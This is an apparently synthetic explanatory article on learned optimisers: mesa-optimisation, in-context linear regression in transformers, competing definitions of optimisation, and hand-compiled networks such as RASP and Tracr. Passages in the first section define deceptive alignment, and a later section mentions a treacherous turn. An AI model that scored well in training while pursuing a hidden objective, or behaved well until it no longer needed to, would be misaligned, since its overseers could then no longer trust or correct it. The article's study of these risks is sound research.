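# Hand-built algorithms as a baseline for studying optimisers that neural networks learn

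## Learned optimisers, attention and in-context learning

A learned optimiser is an optimisation procedure that a neural network learns during training and then runs internally. Learned optimisers concern AI safety researchers because nobody chooses what they optimise. They are also hard to recognise, because a trained network is a long list of numbers with no description of the algorithm they implement. One way to study them is to write a known algorithm into a network's weights by hand and compare that network with a trained one. Much of this work uses small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and gives them linear regression problems.

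### Training, and optimisers inside the result

A neural network computes an output from an input by means of many adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. To train it, engineers choose a loss, a single number that is high when the outputs are bad, and run an algorithm that changes the weights so as to lower it. The usual algorithm is gradient descent. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares it to finding the lowest point of a dark landscape with a ball: one lets the ball roll a little, stops it, and repeats. With weights $\theta$ and loss $J$, one step is

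$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \epsilon\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta}.$$

The gradient $\partial J/\partial\theta$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate $\epsilon$ sets the length of the step. If $\epsilon$ is small enough, each step lowers the loss by about $\epsilon$ times the squared length of the gradient, whatever the network computes. Repeated steps lead towards a local minimum, which may not be the lowest point overall.

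Gradient descent is an optimiser, and the network it trains might be one too. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the standard vocabulary for this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A planning program fits this definition. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but does not fit, because it was the designer who searched for a shape that would work. Most image classifiers resemble the bottle cap, because training has optimised them for low error but they do not optimise anything themselves. Since the definition is about internal structure, good performance alone cannot show that a system meets it. Hubinger and colleagues conceded that "optimiser" had no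 general and precise definition, and later writers have defined the term differently.

"Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems" calls the training procedure the *base optimiser* and the loss or reward that it improves the *base objective*. If the trained network itself runs an optimisation procedure, the network is a *mesa-optimiser* (the prefix is meant as the opposite of "meta"), and the quantity that procedure improves is the *mesa-objective*. The term "mesa-optimiser" refers to the whole network and does not imply a second agent hidden inside it. Programmers write down the base objective, whereas the mesa-objective is whatever happened to produce good results during training.

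This leaves two gaps that could open between what people want and what a system does. *Outer alignment* is the problem of making the base objective match the programmers' intentions, and *inner alignment* is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues summarise the second relationship in two lines, in which $\pi$ is a policy, that is, a rule for choosing actions:

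$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big].$$

The mesa-objective affects the first expression only through the behaviour it produces, so two mesa-objectives that produce the same behaviour in training score equally well. Suppose training rewards an agent for reaching the door in a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent that optimises for reaching doors and one that optimises for reaching red things earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the first agent goes to the door, while the second competently makes its way to the furniture. Hubinger and colleagues call the second agent *pseudo-aligned*. They call a mesa-optimiser *robustly aligned* only if its objective continues to agree with the base objective in new conditions. In the case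 that worried them most, *deceptive alignment*, the mesa-optimiser has enough information about the base objective to score well on it in training while its own objective remains different.

### Why training might produce an optimiser

The 2019 paper predicted mesa-optimisation mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time, so it offered theoretical considerations rather than examples. Its main reason was that systems facing more varied situations are more likely to need search. A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly without search. Chess and Go have far too many positions for that, and the best programs of 2019 combined learned heuristics with a tree search that programmers had built in. A network that had to play chess well without the built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like it.

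They turned this into a toy model. An environment contains $N$ kinds of situation, each of which calls for its own policy. The base optimiser has $P$ bits of optimisation power to spend, where one bit halves the set of candidates. It spends $f(x)$ bits on giving the network an internal search worth $x$ bits, and it must spread what remains over all $N$ situations. The internal search, by contrast, applies in full to whichever situation comes up. Each situation then receives

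$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits in total. One more bit of internal search costs $f'(x)/N$ in lost tuning and gains a whole bit, so it pays for itself as long as $f'(x)$ is below $N$. The more varied the environment, the more internal search is worth having. Hubinger and colleagues admitted that the model makes many questionable assumptions. The one that carries most weight is that the situations have nothing in common. Where one heuristic serves thousands of them, tuning goes much further than the formula allows, and the advantage of search shrinks.

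Compression is another reason training may produce learned optimisers. A general method for finding paths is shorter than a list of every turn through a long maze, and it also solves other mazes. Training tends to favour simple functions, so it may favour the method over the list even when it uses only one maze. Larger networks, and networks that can store intermediate results, can implement more such methods. Training data that includes people may have a similar effect, because people often act as optimisers and the machinery that predicts them could also be used to optimise.

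Other considerations suggest that training may not produce a learned optimiser. An optimisation algorithm may bring no benefit until a large part of it is in place, and gradient descent, which makes small local changes, might then never reach it. Pressure to run fast favours ready-made heuristics over search. Programmers can also supply the search themselves, which reduces the need for the network to learn it. Hubinger and colleagues described their work as "still only speculative". Some later accounts state the argument for learned optimisers more confidently. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on AI governance, lists three pressures that "render mesa-optimization likely in capable systems" and cites earlier work for them. Arguments about what training tends to favour cannot establish what a particular network contains. That requires examining the network's computations, which in current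 systems are mostly those of a transformer.

### How a transformer computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this process in terms of a *residual stream*, in which each layer adds something to the vector at each position in the text instead of replacing it. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token. Iterative algorithms also add one correction after another to an estimate, so a stack of layers is a natural place to run one.

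Each layer has two parts. The feed-forward block, or multilayer perceptron, transforms the vector at each position separately. The attention block moves information between positions using three vectors that it computes from every token: a query, a key and a value. The queries and keys determine how much each token contributes to the update at another position, and the values determine what it contributes. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with the phrase "A scared, winged creature". A query at "creature" can match keys that mark adjectives, and the values from "scared" and "winged" then enter the vector at "creature", where they help predict the verb that follows.

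In symbols, let $e_j$ be the vector of token $j$. Three learned matrices give its query $q_j = W_Q e_j$, key $k_j = W_K e_j$ and value $v_j = W_V e_j$. One attention head, the basic unit of an attention block, performs the update

$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P\sum_i a_{ij}\,v_i, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\!\left(k_i\cdot q_j/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_m \exp\!\left(k_m\cdot q_j/\sqrt{d_k}\right)},$$

where $P$ is another learned matrix and $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. In a language model the sums run only over token $j$ and the tokens before it. The function on the right is the *softmax*. It turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to one and gives the highest scores most of the total: scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

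*Linear self-attention* leaves the softmax out and uses the plain dot products as weights:

$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P\sum_i v_i\,(k_i\cdot q_j) = e_j + P\Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}\Big) q_j.$$

The weights can now be negative and need not add up to one, and the layer only multiplies and adds. In the second form of the equation, the input tokens jointly define a matrix, which the layer applies to the query. This version suits hand-built algorithms because the layer builds a small linear model from its input and immediately uses it. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) changed the standard attention layer only in this way and found explicit weights with which one such layer carries out one step of gradient descent.

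### Linear regression and its solvers

The problem on which they took that step was linear regression, which is simple enough for every standard solution to fit on one line. The data are $N$ examples, each an input vector $x_i$ with $d$ entries and a target number $y_i$. The task is to find a weight vector $w$ such that $w\cdot x_i$ comes close to $y_i$. The usual loss is the squared error

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w\cdot x_i - y_i)^2,$$

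and one step of gradient descent on it, with learning rate $\eta$, is

$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w\cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i.$$

Each example contributes its input multiplied by the current error on that example. The constant in front of the sum differs between papers, but it only rescales the learning rate.

Regression can also do without iteration. If the rows of a matrix $X$ hold the inputs and a vector $y$ holds the targets, the *least-squares* solution, the $w$ with the smallest total squared error, is

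$$w = (X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}y.$$

*Ridge regression* minimises the total squared error plus a penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ on large weights, and its solution is

$$w = (X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}y,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives least squares back. The penalty helps when the targets are noisy, because it keeps $w$ from following the noise.

When the examples determine a single best $w$, gradient descent with a suitable learning rate approaches the least-squares solution. With fewer examples than input dimensions, the least-squares formula fails because $X^{\top}X$ has no inverse, and many vectors $w$ fit the data perfectly. Which one is found depends on the algorithm, so these cases are useful for telling algorithms apart. For example, gradient descent that starts from zero ends at the shortest of these vectors.

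### Learning from the prompt

In-context learning occurs when examples in a model's input improve its predictions while its weights stay fixed. A language model given the text "sea: mer, house: maison, bread:" will probably continue with "pain". The two examples establish the task without an explicit instruction to translate into French.

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) studied this under controlled conditions in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* by replacing the words with numbers. They drew a random $w$, used it to compute targets for random inputs, and gave a transformer the sequence $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots$, in which it had to predict each target from the pairs before it. Every training sequence used a new $w$, so the transformer could not store the answer in its weights. Anything it gained from the examples had to come from the *forward pass*, the single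 run of computation from input to output.

This set-up has two levels of learning. The base optimiser adjusts the transformer's weights over many regression problems, and the base objective is the error of its predictions. If the forward pass fits a $w$ to the examples in the prompt by gradient descent, that procedure is a mesa-optimiser, and its mesa-objective is the squared error on those examples. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues used the term in this sense. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) extended it to networks that learn only to predict the next element of a sequence, and described the fitted parameters as held in the model's short-term memory, separate from its learned weights. The two objectives are similar here but not identical, because the mesa-objective measures error on examples already seen, while the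 base objective measures error on an answer still to come.

A network's output on a single prompt can rule out some algorithms but not others. Suppose the prompt contains the input-output pairs (1, 2) and (2, 5), followed by the input 4. Least squares gives a slope of 12/5 = 2.4 and predicts 9.6. Ridge regression with $\lambda = 1$ gives a slope of 12/6 = 2 and predicts 8. Gradient descent that starts at zero with $\eta = 0.2$ reaches a slope of 1.2 after one step and 1.8 after two, and each further step halves the remaining distance to 2.4. With $\eta = 0.4$, it reaches 2.4 in one step. A network that answers 9.6 might therefore be solving least squares exactly or taking a single gradient step. Changing the second pair to (3, 5) would distinguish the two, because least squares then predicts 6.8 while the same single step predicts 13.6.

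Testing more prompts can rule out more candidates, but some algorithms give nearly the same answers on every prompt. For example, the closed formula and a long run of gradient descent nearly agree whenever the data determine a single answer. Some candidates, such as averaging the targets of the most similar examples, don't optimise anything. Researchers who accept that trained transformers contain a regression solver still disagree about which one. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that they use a second-order method, which uses the loss's curvature as well as its gradient, rather than plain gradient descent. This raises the question of how to tell whether a network that behaves like an optimiser contains one, and which one.

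## What it takes for a network to run an optimisation procedure

Deciding whether a network contains an optimiser requires a definition that applies to its internal computations. Hubinger and colleagues gave such a definition in 2019. They call a system an optimiser if it is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system".

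For a trained network, the definition comes down to four things that a researcher can look for:

1. The network holds several candidate solutions, or one running solution that it revises.
2. It computes a score for them, or something that does the work of a score, such as the direction in which the score improves.
3. A rule uses the score to choose among the candidates or to revise the running solution.
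4. The network's output causally depends on the solution that results.

In a transformer that solves regression problems by gradient descent, the running solution would be the weight vector $w$, and the score would be the squared error on the examples in the prompt. The rule would be the gradient step, and the output would be $w\cdot x$ for the last input $x$. The 2019 definition does not mention the fourth part, the output. Without it, a network could run a search whose result has no effect on its output and still count as an optimiser.

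The second part is looser than "explicitly represented" suggests, and a small program shows why it has to be. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, finds the square root of two by gradient descent on $(x^2-2)^2$. The program starts at $x = 1$ and repeats the step

$$x \leftarrow x - 0.001\cdot 4x(x^2-2).$$

The program also computes $(x^2-2)^2$ on every pass and stores it in a variable called "objective". No later line uses that variable, so deleting it would leave the answer unchanged. The objective affects the result only through its slope. Gradient descent on a regression problem likewise needs the error on each example but never the total. A strict reader could therefore deny that either procedure represents its objective. Hubinger and colleagues cannot have meant such a strict reading, since they count learning algorithms as optimisers.

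Too loose a reading causes the opposite problem, because it counts ordinary image classifiers as optimisers. A classifier gives every possible label a number and outputs the label with the highest one, so it seems to have candidates, a score and a rule. Similarly, Hobbhahn and Peigné (2023), in *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, note that an attention layer could be called a search because it scans many tokens and reweights them, but they find this an unhelpful way to think about transformers. Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers are generally not optimisers. A definition that excludes them has to require that the score come from evaluating the candidates, for example by predicting what a plan would lead to or by measuring how well a $w$ fits the data. A classifier's number for "cat" sums up the evidence in the image and does not evaluate what would follow from answering "cat".

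### Systems that only look like optimisers

The bottle cap in the 2019 paper came from an earlier essay, Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*. Filan was arguing against a common type of definition, which says that a system optimises an objective if the objective's value is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or acted randomly. A bottle cap meets this definition because the water would evaporate or spill without it. Filan admitted that a defender could say a cap is easier to describe as a rigid object than as an optimiser, so he added a second example, his own liver. The liver is hard to describe, and his bank balance would be much lower without it because he could not earn money. It still seems wrong to say that the liver optimises his bank balance. Designers made the cap and evolution made the liver, which explains why each is useful without any search happening inside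 it.

The same test can also miss real optimisers. Filan's later essay *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* adapts a thought experiment from moral philosophy to construct such cases. If a backup planner takes over whenever the main planner breaks, removing the main planner makes no difference to the objective, even though it was doing the optimising. If a network has such backups, deleting a component and measuring the loss will not show whether the output depended on that component.

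Filan wanted a definition that researchers could check by reading an algorithm's source code, because one purpose of identifying optimisers is to avoid running the dangerous ones. In a later review of his own essay, he wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had developed such a definition. Researchers can use the four parts as a guide to what to look for, but the parts do not fill this gap because deciding what counts as a candidate or a score still requires judgement.

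A system can appear to pursue an objective without running an optimisation procedure. Hubinger and colleagues call this apparent objective the *behavioural objective* and define it as the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a method of inferring rewards from behaviour, would recover. Every system has one, even a bottle cap, for which it could be a function that equals 1 if the cap does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. The mesa-objective is the one that the internal optimisation procedure actually uses, so only an optimiser has one.

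A network can also contain an optimiser without choosing its own outputs by optimisation. A navigation program might call a square-root routine like Flint's whenever it needs a distance. The routine minimises a function of one number, but nobody could tell from that function where the program sends its users. Similarly, a language model might fit a small regression in its middle layers and use the result as one of many inputs to its prediction of the next word. That component's mesa-objective would be squared error, but squared error would not be the model's goal. In networks that have a layer with a fixed solver, engineers put the optimiser there, so its presence is not evidence about what training tends to produce.

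### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, a response to the 2019 paper, Demski argued that the word "optimiser" covers two different things. A *selection* process tries possible solutions, gets feedback on each and outputs one. Trying one solution does not change how good the others are, and only the final choice counts. Natural selection is an example, and so is simulated annealing, a search method that makes random changes to a solution and becomes less likely over time to accept changes that make it worse. Demski's simplest example is a filter that accepts some items and rejects others, which can optimise only weakly because it makes a single pass.

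A *control* process follows one path through the world, and every decision along the way affects the outcome. A heat-seeking missile, for example, cannot fly ten routes and keep the best. Thermostats and plants are also controllers. A plant achieves complicated things in a complicated environment, although no part of it appears to represent a target.

The 2019 definition covers selection but not control. Demski gives the example of a guided missile that keeps a simple model of its target's position and calculates its course from fixed formulae. The missile represents an objective and works out how to reach it, but it is not an optimiser by that definition because it never compares alternative courses. A chess program does both selection and control, since it controls the course of a game and chooses each move by selecting among many lines of play. According to Demski, the best way anyone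 knows to make a controller powerful is to put a search inside it.

Demski tried several ways to make the distinction between selection and control precise and found counterexamples to each. One criterion for selection is perfect feedback, but stochastic gradient descent is selection and often has imperfect feedback. A better criterion is whether only the end result matters, but evolution is also selection and looks more like a process in which every outcome matters. He left selection and control as two clusters of examples.

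A transformer that fits a $w$ during its forward pass would be doing selection, because the intermediate values of $w$ have no effect outside the network. The four-part test is meant to detect this kind of optimiser. It can miss a network that steers towards some outcome through well-tuned reactions, as a plant does, and such a network may still be dangerous. Demski thought it could be severely misaligned, but he did not expect it to plan a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it works out that it no longer needs to.

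### Definitions based on behaviour

Flint's essay proposes a definition that covers both clusters. An *optimising system* tends to move from any point in a large set of configurations, the basin of attraction, towards a much smaller set of target configurations, even when something disturbs it on the way. A growing tree is an optimising system because it keeps growing towards full size after someone cuts off a branch. Billiard balls in motion are not, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. Nor is a capped bottle of water. If a water molecule starts outside the bottle, nothing moves it inside, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. Flint declines to say whether the liver is an optimiser. He compares the question to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting, and thinks one should ask about the whole system instead.

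The square-root program is one of Flint's main examples. If someone overwrites $x$ while the program is running, later steps correct the change, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer. The basin is smaller than Flint describes, since he includes every number the computer can represent. With his step size, a negative $x$ can lead to $-\sqrt{2}$, an $x$ of exactly zero stops the program at once, and an $x$ above about 22 makes the steps grow without limit.

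His idea also suggests an experiment on networks. For the earlier examples (1, 2) and (2, 5), each gradient step with $\eta = 0.2$ halves the distance to the best slope of 2.4. If a researcher overwrote the slope with 10 in a network running these steps, with ten steps left, the final slope would be within 0.01 of 2.4. A network that fixed its answer early and only carried it forward would keep the full error.

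The definition counts a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley as optimisation. The essay *Defining optimization* lists such cases as a difficulty for most attempts at a definition, because people usually care about optimisation that is surprising or impressive. A review that appears with Flint's essay objects that the definition ignores learning. An agent can steer many different environments without knowing in advance which one it is in, and the review argues that a definition that omits this ability puts the risk from AI in the same class as pandemics and runaway global warming.

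Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, rely on behaviour alone. They compare two ways of describing a system: as a device, by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, or as an agent, by a goal that it pursues. With equal prior odds, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d},$$

where $M_g$ is the probability of the observed actions averaged over possible goals, and $M_d$ is their probability averaged over possible rules. Orseau and colleagues tried this in a small grid world. The agents there could pursue one of four coloured objects, while the devices reacted only to the cell in front of them and their own last move. Some paths fitted the agent description better and others the device description.

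A thermostat is on the borderline between a device and an agent, because the device description, "heat when it is too cold", is about as simple as the agent description, "keep the temperature near the setting". The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, can play well as a purely reactive system, without any tree search. Its description as a device is a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas the agent description, "it wants to win at Go", is short. Orseau and colleagues therefore say there is a strong case for describing it as an agent, although that description can be useful without anyone finding a search inside the network.

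### Six cases that test the definitions

The table applies the four parts to six systems. The last column shows whether the computation itself recovers when someone changes an intermediate value, which is how Flint's definition applies to a program.

| System | Candidates or running solution | Score | Rule that uses the score | Output depends on the result | Recovers from a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
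| Lookup table of best chess moves | No | No | No | No result to depend on | No |
| Closed-form least squares | Only the final $w$ | No | No | Yes | No |
| One gradient step from zero | A start and an end | Barely | Once | Yes | Partly at best |
| Many gradient steps | Yes | Through its gradient | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Breadth-first search | Yes | Yes: goal reached or not | Yes | Yes | Often not |
| Stack of heuristics | Some | In pieces | In places | Yes | Varies |

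Hubinger and colleagues say that a tabular model, which learns the output for each input separately, can never be a mesa-optimiser. This rules out a table of chess moves, even if a thorough search produced every entry. Yet an opponent would see a player that heads for a win from a wide range of positions and adapts when someone moves a piece. By Flint's definition, the table and the game together could form an optimising system. Orseau and colleagues' method would also favour the description "it tries to win" over one that lists every entry.

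The least-squares formula gives the $w$ with the smallest squared error without computing any errors, because whoever derived it had already done the minimisation by setting the gradient to zero and solving for $w$. The formula counts as an optimiser if the term covers anything that solves an optimisation problem, but not if an optimiser has to search. Flint's definition also excludes it, because there is no intermediate estimate to disturb. A network that used the formula would still have to invert $X^{\top}X$. If it did so by successive approximation, it would have a running estimate of the inverse, but not of $w$.

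One gradient step is the hardest case. When $w$ starts at zero, every prediction is zero and the error on each example is simply minus its target. The step reduces to

$$w = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,x_i.$$

The first step multiplies each input by its target and adds up the results. It doesn't compare a real guess with the data or check whether the new $w$ is better than the old one. One could describe the sum as a measure of how inputs and targets vary together, without mentioning optimisation. Demski's one-pass filter suggests a lenient reading, in which the step is a weak form of selection. On a strict reading, a search must evaluate at least one guess and act on the result. A second step would do this, because its errors depend on the $w$ that the first step produced.

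Breadth-first search finds a path by examining every position one move from the start, then every position two moves away, and so on until it reaches the goal. Its score is a yes or a no, like the reward in Hubinger and colleagues' maze example, which is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. The search passes all four parts easily. But it is fragile in Flint's sense because it does not return to places it has already seen, so it may miss the goal if someone deletes a position from the list still to be explored. Of the six systems, only the long run of gradient descent clearly passes under both definitions.

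### Would a real network run a clean search?

Hobbhahn and Peigné argue that trained networks will mostly resemble the last row of the table. They compare a network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move. The grandmaster has no time for a proper tree search and relies on rules of thumb learned from years of play and many longer searches. The move approximates the result of an optimisation, but the grandmaster is not optimising at that moment. Hobbhahn and Peigné expect current networks to combine heuristics with fragments of search rather than run a "clean" algorithm, meaning one that repeats the same simple step or would be easy to write as a short program.

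Hobbhahn and Peigné's main reason is the network's architecture. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights, so repeating a step means learning a similar computation several times, which wastes space. A network with $n$ layers that could run only $n$ steps of tree search would probably do better to use those layers for heuristics. Superposition, a network's ability to represent many features at once in overlapping form, also favours compressed shortcuts that do several things in parallel. And most tasks do not require open-ended search. Hobbhahn and Peigné also mention that AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo, reached an Elo rating of 3055 without its tree search. They concede that the network could either be simulating moves internally or have very good heuristics.

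If Hobbhahn and Peigné are right, mesa-optimisation is a matter of degree. It would increase gradually from one generation of models to the next, with no clear sign of when a model starts to optimise. Researchers might also learn little about large networks from studying toy ones. Hobbhahn and Peigné compare this to studying how babies plan their hand movements in order to learn how adults would plan to take over the world.

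Experiments could refute two predictions about what trained networks learn. The first is that networks trained to solve mazes, play chess or pack a knapsack will not rediscover the algorithms people use for these problems. The second is that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 will use different internal circuits for chess and Go, although one search algorithm could serve both games.

Several readers disagreed in the discussion under the essay. One saw a contradiction in the argument about space, because if superposition lets a network do so much at once, the network also has room to repeat a useful search step in every layer. The same reader thought the knapsack prediction depends on size. The knapsack problem is to choose the most valuable set of items under a weight limit, and the standard dynamic programming solution finds the best value for a limit of 1, then 2, and so on, building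 each answer from earlier ones. A transformer with more layers than the weight limit has room for these steps and might well learn them, while one with fewer layers might learn an approximation.

The argument about repetition also depends on the architecture, as Hobbhahn and Peigné acknowledge. A recurrent network applies the same weights many times, so it needs only one copy of a step. Researchers have since studied a recurrent network as a planner in the box-pushing game Sokoban.

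In the discussion, one reader also cited three papers on in-context learning, including regression studies by von Oswald and colleagues and by Akyürek and colleagues, as a sign that models carry out literal gradient descent. One of the two authors replied that the evidence did not seem very conclusive and that they had treated the idea as an initial hypothesis. A later commenter defended the evidence with experiments by Garg and colleagues (2022), in which twelve-layer transformers learned small neural networks from examples in the prompt. The transformers performed about as well as a network trained on the same examples with 5,000 steps of gradient descent, and averaging the nearest examples could not explain the result. The commenter also noted that Akyürek and colleagues could read an estimate of $w$ from a transformer's activations, and that the estimate seemed to improve in later layers.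 This improvement would be expected if the model were updating a running solution, but neither finding identifies the update rule or shows that the output depends on the estimate.

The author who had doubted the evidence also said that finding the dynamic programming algorithm in a network trained on knapsack problems would change their view "quite a bit". To recognise that algorithm, a researcher would first need to know what it looks like in a transformer's weights.

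## Why researchers build networks by hand

Researchers can learn what an algorithm looks like in a network's weights by putting it there themselves. A *construction* is a network whose weights someone has set, by hand or with a compiler, so that it provably runs a known algorithm, called the *reference algorithm*. Researchers build constructions for three reasons. First, a construction proves that an architecture can express an algorithm and shows how many layers and dimensions are enough. Second, it turns a vague suspicion, such as "this network may be doing gradient descent", into a precise hypothesis about which component computes what. Third, researchers know how the construction works, so they can use it to check interpretability tools, which are methods for working out how a network produces its outputs.

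### From a program to weights

Setting every weight individually is slow, so researchers have designed programming languages for transformers. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a language in which every operation corresponds to a part of a transformer. A RASP variable holds one value for each token. An elementwise operation changes each value separately, as a feed-forward block does. To move information between tokens, a program *selects* a set of tokens for each position and *aggregates* their values by averaging, as an attention head does.

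Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, described a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Their main example computes, at every position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The program marks each x with a 1 and every other token with a 0. For each position it then selects the token there and all earlier ones, and averages their marks. The input x, a, c, x gives these values:

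| Token | Mark | Tokens selected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | x | 1 |
| a | 0 | x, a | 1/2 |
| c | 0 | x, a, c | 1/3 |
| x | 1 | x, a, c, x | 1/2 |

Tracr first draws the program as a graph of operations and works out every value that each variable could take. This is possible because the vocabulary and the input length are limited. It then translates each operation separately into a feed-forward or attention block, assigns the blocks to layers, gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, and writes out the weight matrices. The example needs 14 dimensions, of which twelve hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the result.

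The feed-forward block that computes the marks is a lookup table from letters to 0 or 1. The attention head selects positions and averages their marks. Tracr represents each position as a vector with a single 1 in it, so a matrix of zeros and ones can give each pair of positions a score of 1 if the key's position is no later than the query's, and 0 otherwise. Tracr multiplies these scores by 100 before the softmax. At the letter c, the three tokens so far each score 100 and the final x scores 0, so the softmax gives each of the three a weight of one third and the final x practically none. The head averages the marks 1, 0 and 0 and writes 1/3 into the dimension for the result. Softmax weights have to add up to one even when a program selects nothing, so Tracr adds a marker token at the start of the input to receive the attention in that case.

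A RASP program also shows how many layers and heads are enough for a task. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on some of the tasks they had programmed and found that the programs helped predict how many of each the trained networks needed. They also compared the trained networks' attention patterns with the programs'. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) reports that the similarity varied from task to task, and that the patterns for reversing a string matched only partly.

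RASP and Tracr suit discrete tasks such as sorting and counting. Tracr's attention heads cannot use real numbers as queries or keys, but a gradient step on a regression problem multiplies real-valued inputs together inside the attention layer. Von Oswald and colleagues wrote the matrices for that step by hand, without a compiler.

### An inference that fails

Once a construction exists and a trained network does the same job, it is tempting to argue as follows:

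1. A transformer can run algorithm A.
2. Algorithm A solves the task.
3. This trained transformer solves the task.
4. Therefore, this trained transformer runs algorithm A.

The conclusion can be false even if all three premises are true. For example, the *parity* task is to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. One algorithm goes through the string and flips a stored bit at every 1. Another counts the ones and checks whether the total is odd. Both algorithms are correct and transformers can run either, so the argument would imply that a single network runs both. The premise that the network solves the task is also less certain than it sounds, because researchers have tested the network on only some inputs.

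To hold, the argument would need an extra premise, either that A is the only solution the architecture can express or that training reliably finds A whenever the architecture can express it.

Results on universal computation show that A is not the only solution. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) wrote weights for a transformer whose output becomes its next input. They started from SUBLEQ, a language whose single instruction subtracts one number in memory from another and jumps to a given line if the result is zero or less. This instruction is enough for a universal computer, and nine layers with two heads each can carry it out. The input sequence holds the program, its memory and a scratchpad, and each pass through the network executes one instruction. With a more flexible instruction, thirteen layers can invert a matrix or train a neural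 network by stochastic gradient descent.

Such a machine keeps the same weights whichever program it runs. A looped transformer can run gradient descent in the same sense that a laptop can, but this ability does not show which program either one is running. *Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers* (2024) proves a similar result for a looped 23-layer network made only of feed-forward layers, so attention is not necessary. Giannou and colleagues speculated that models such as GPT-3 might use similar subroutines, but they urged caution because they designed their weights in a completely different way from how developers train real language models.

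The number of layers a construction needs can rule it out for some networks. An ordinary transformer uses each layer once per forward pass, so it would need 1,300 layers to run a program that executes 100 instructions on the thirteen-layer machine. A twelve-layer network cannot contain that construction. It might still contain one that needs fewer layers, because a construction shows that a certain number of layers is enough, not that fewer would fail.

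### What training finds

The other way to repair the argument is to distinguish expressible algorithms from learnable ones. An algorithm is *expressible* if some setting of the weights computes it, and *learnable* if training finds such a setting in practice.

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) proposed predicting learnability with RASP-L, a version of RASP restricted to operations they expected training to find easily. RASP-L allows only small whole numbers, and its programs can compare positions or step to the next one but cannot do other arithmetic with them. They conjectured that a transformer trained on short inputs will probably also work on longer ones if three conditions hold. A single transformer must be able to solve the task at every length, a simple RASP-L program must describe the solution, and the training data must be varied enough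 to rule out any shorter program that fits the data but fails on longer inputs.

The researchers tested this on seven tasks. They could write simple programs for counting, sorting, finding the most frequent symbol and copying a string without repeated symbols. Transformers that had learned to count in sequences of up to 50 numbers were almost perfect on sequences of 100. The researchers had no such program for addition, parity or copying strings with repeats. On addition and parity, the trained networks did no better than chance once the input was five or more tokens longer than in training.

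The conjecture also predicted which changes to a task would help. If a network writes down the running parity at every 1, no single prediction requires a loop, so a short program exists. With this change, most networks trained on strings of more than 35 digits were perfect at length 50. As predicted, writing out intermediate steps made it harder to find the most frequent symbol, because no short program could produce those steps.

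These successes concern behaviour. Zhou and colleagues explicitly do not claim that trained weights resemble compiled ones, although they report some evidence that the counting networks follow their program. A task may also be judged hard only because the programmer missed a short program for it. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that even a short program does not make a task easy to learn, because a large transformer with random initial weights probably mixes many computations chaotically. The architecture matters too. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reports that transformers do better on longer copying, parity and addition problems when they repeat the same layers a number of times that depends on the problem.

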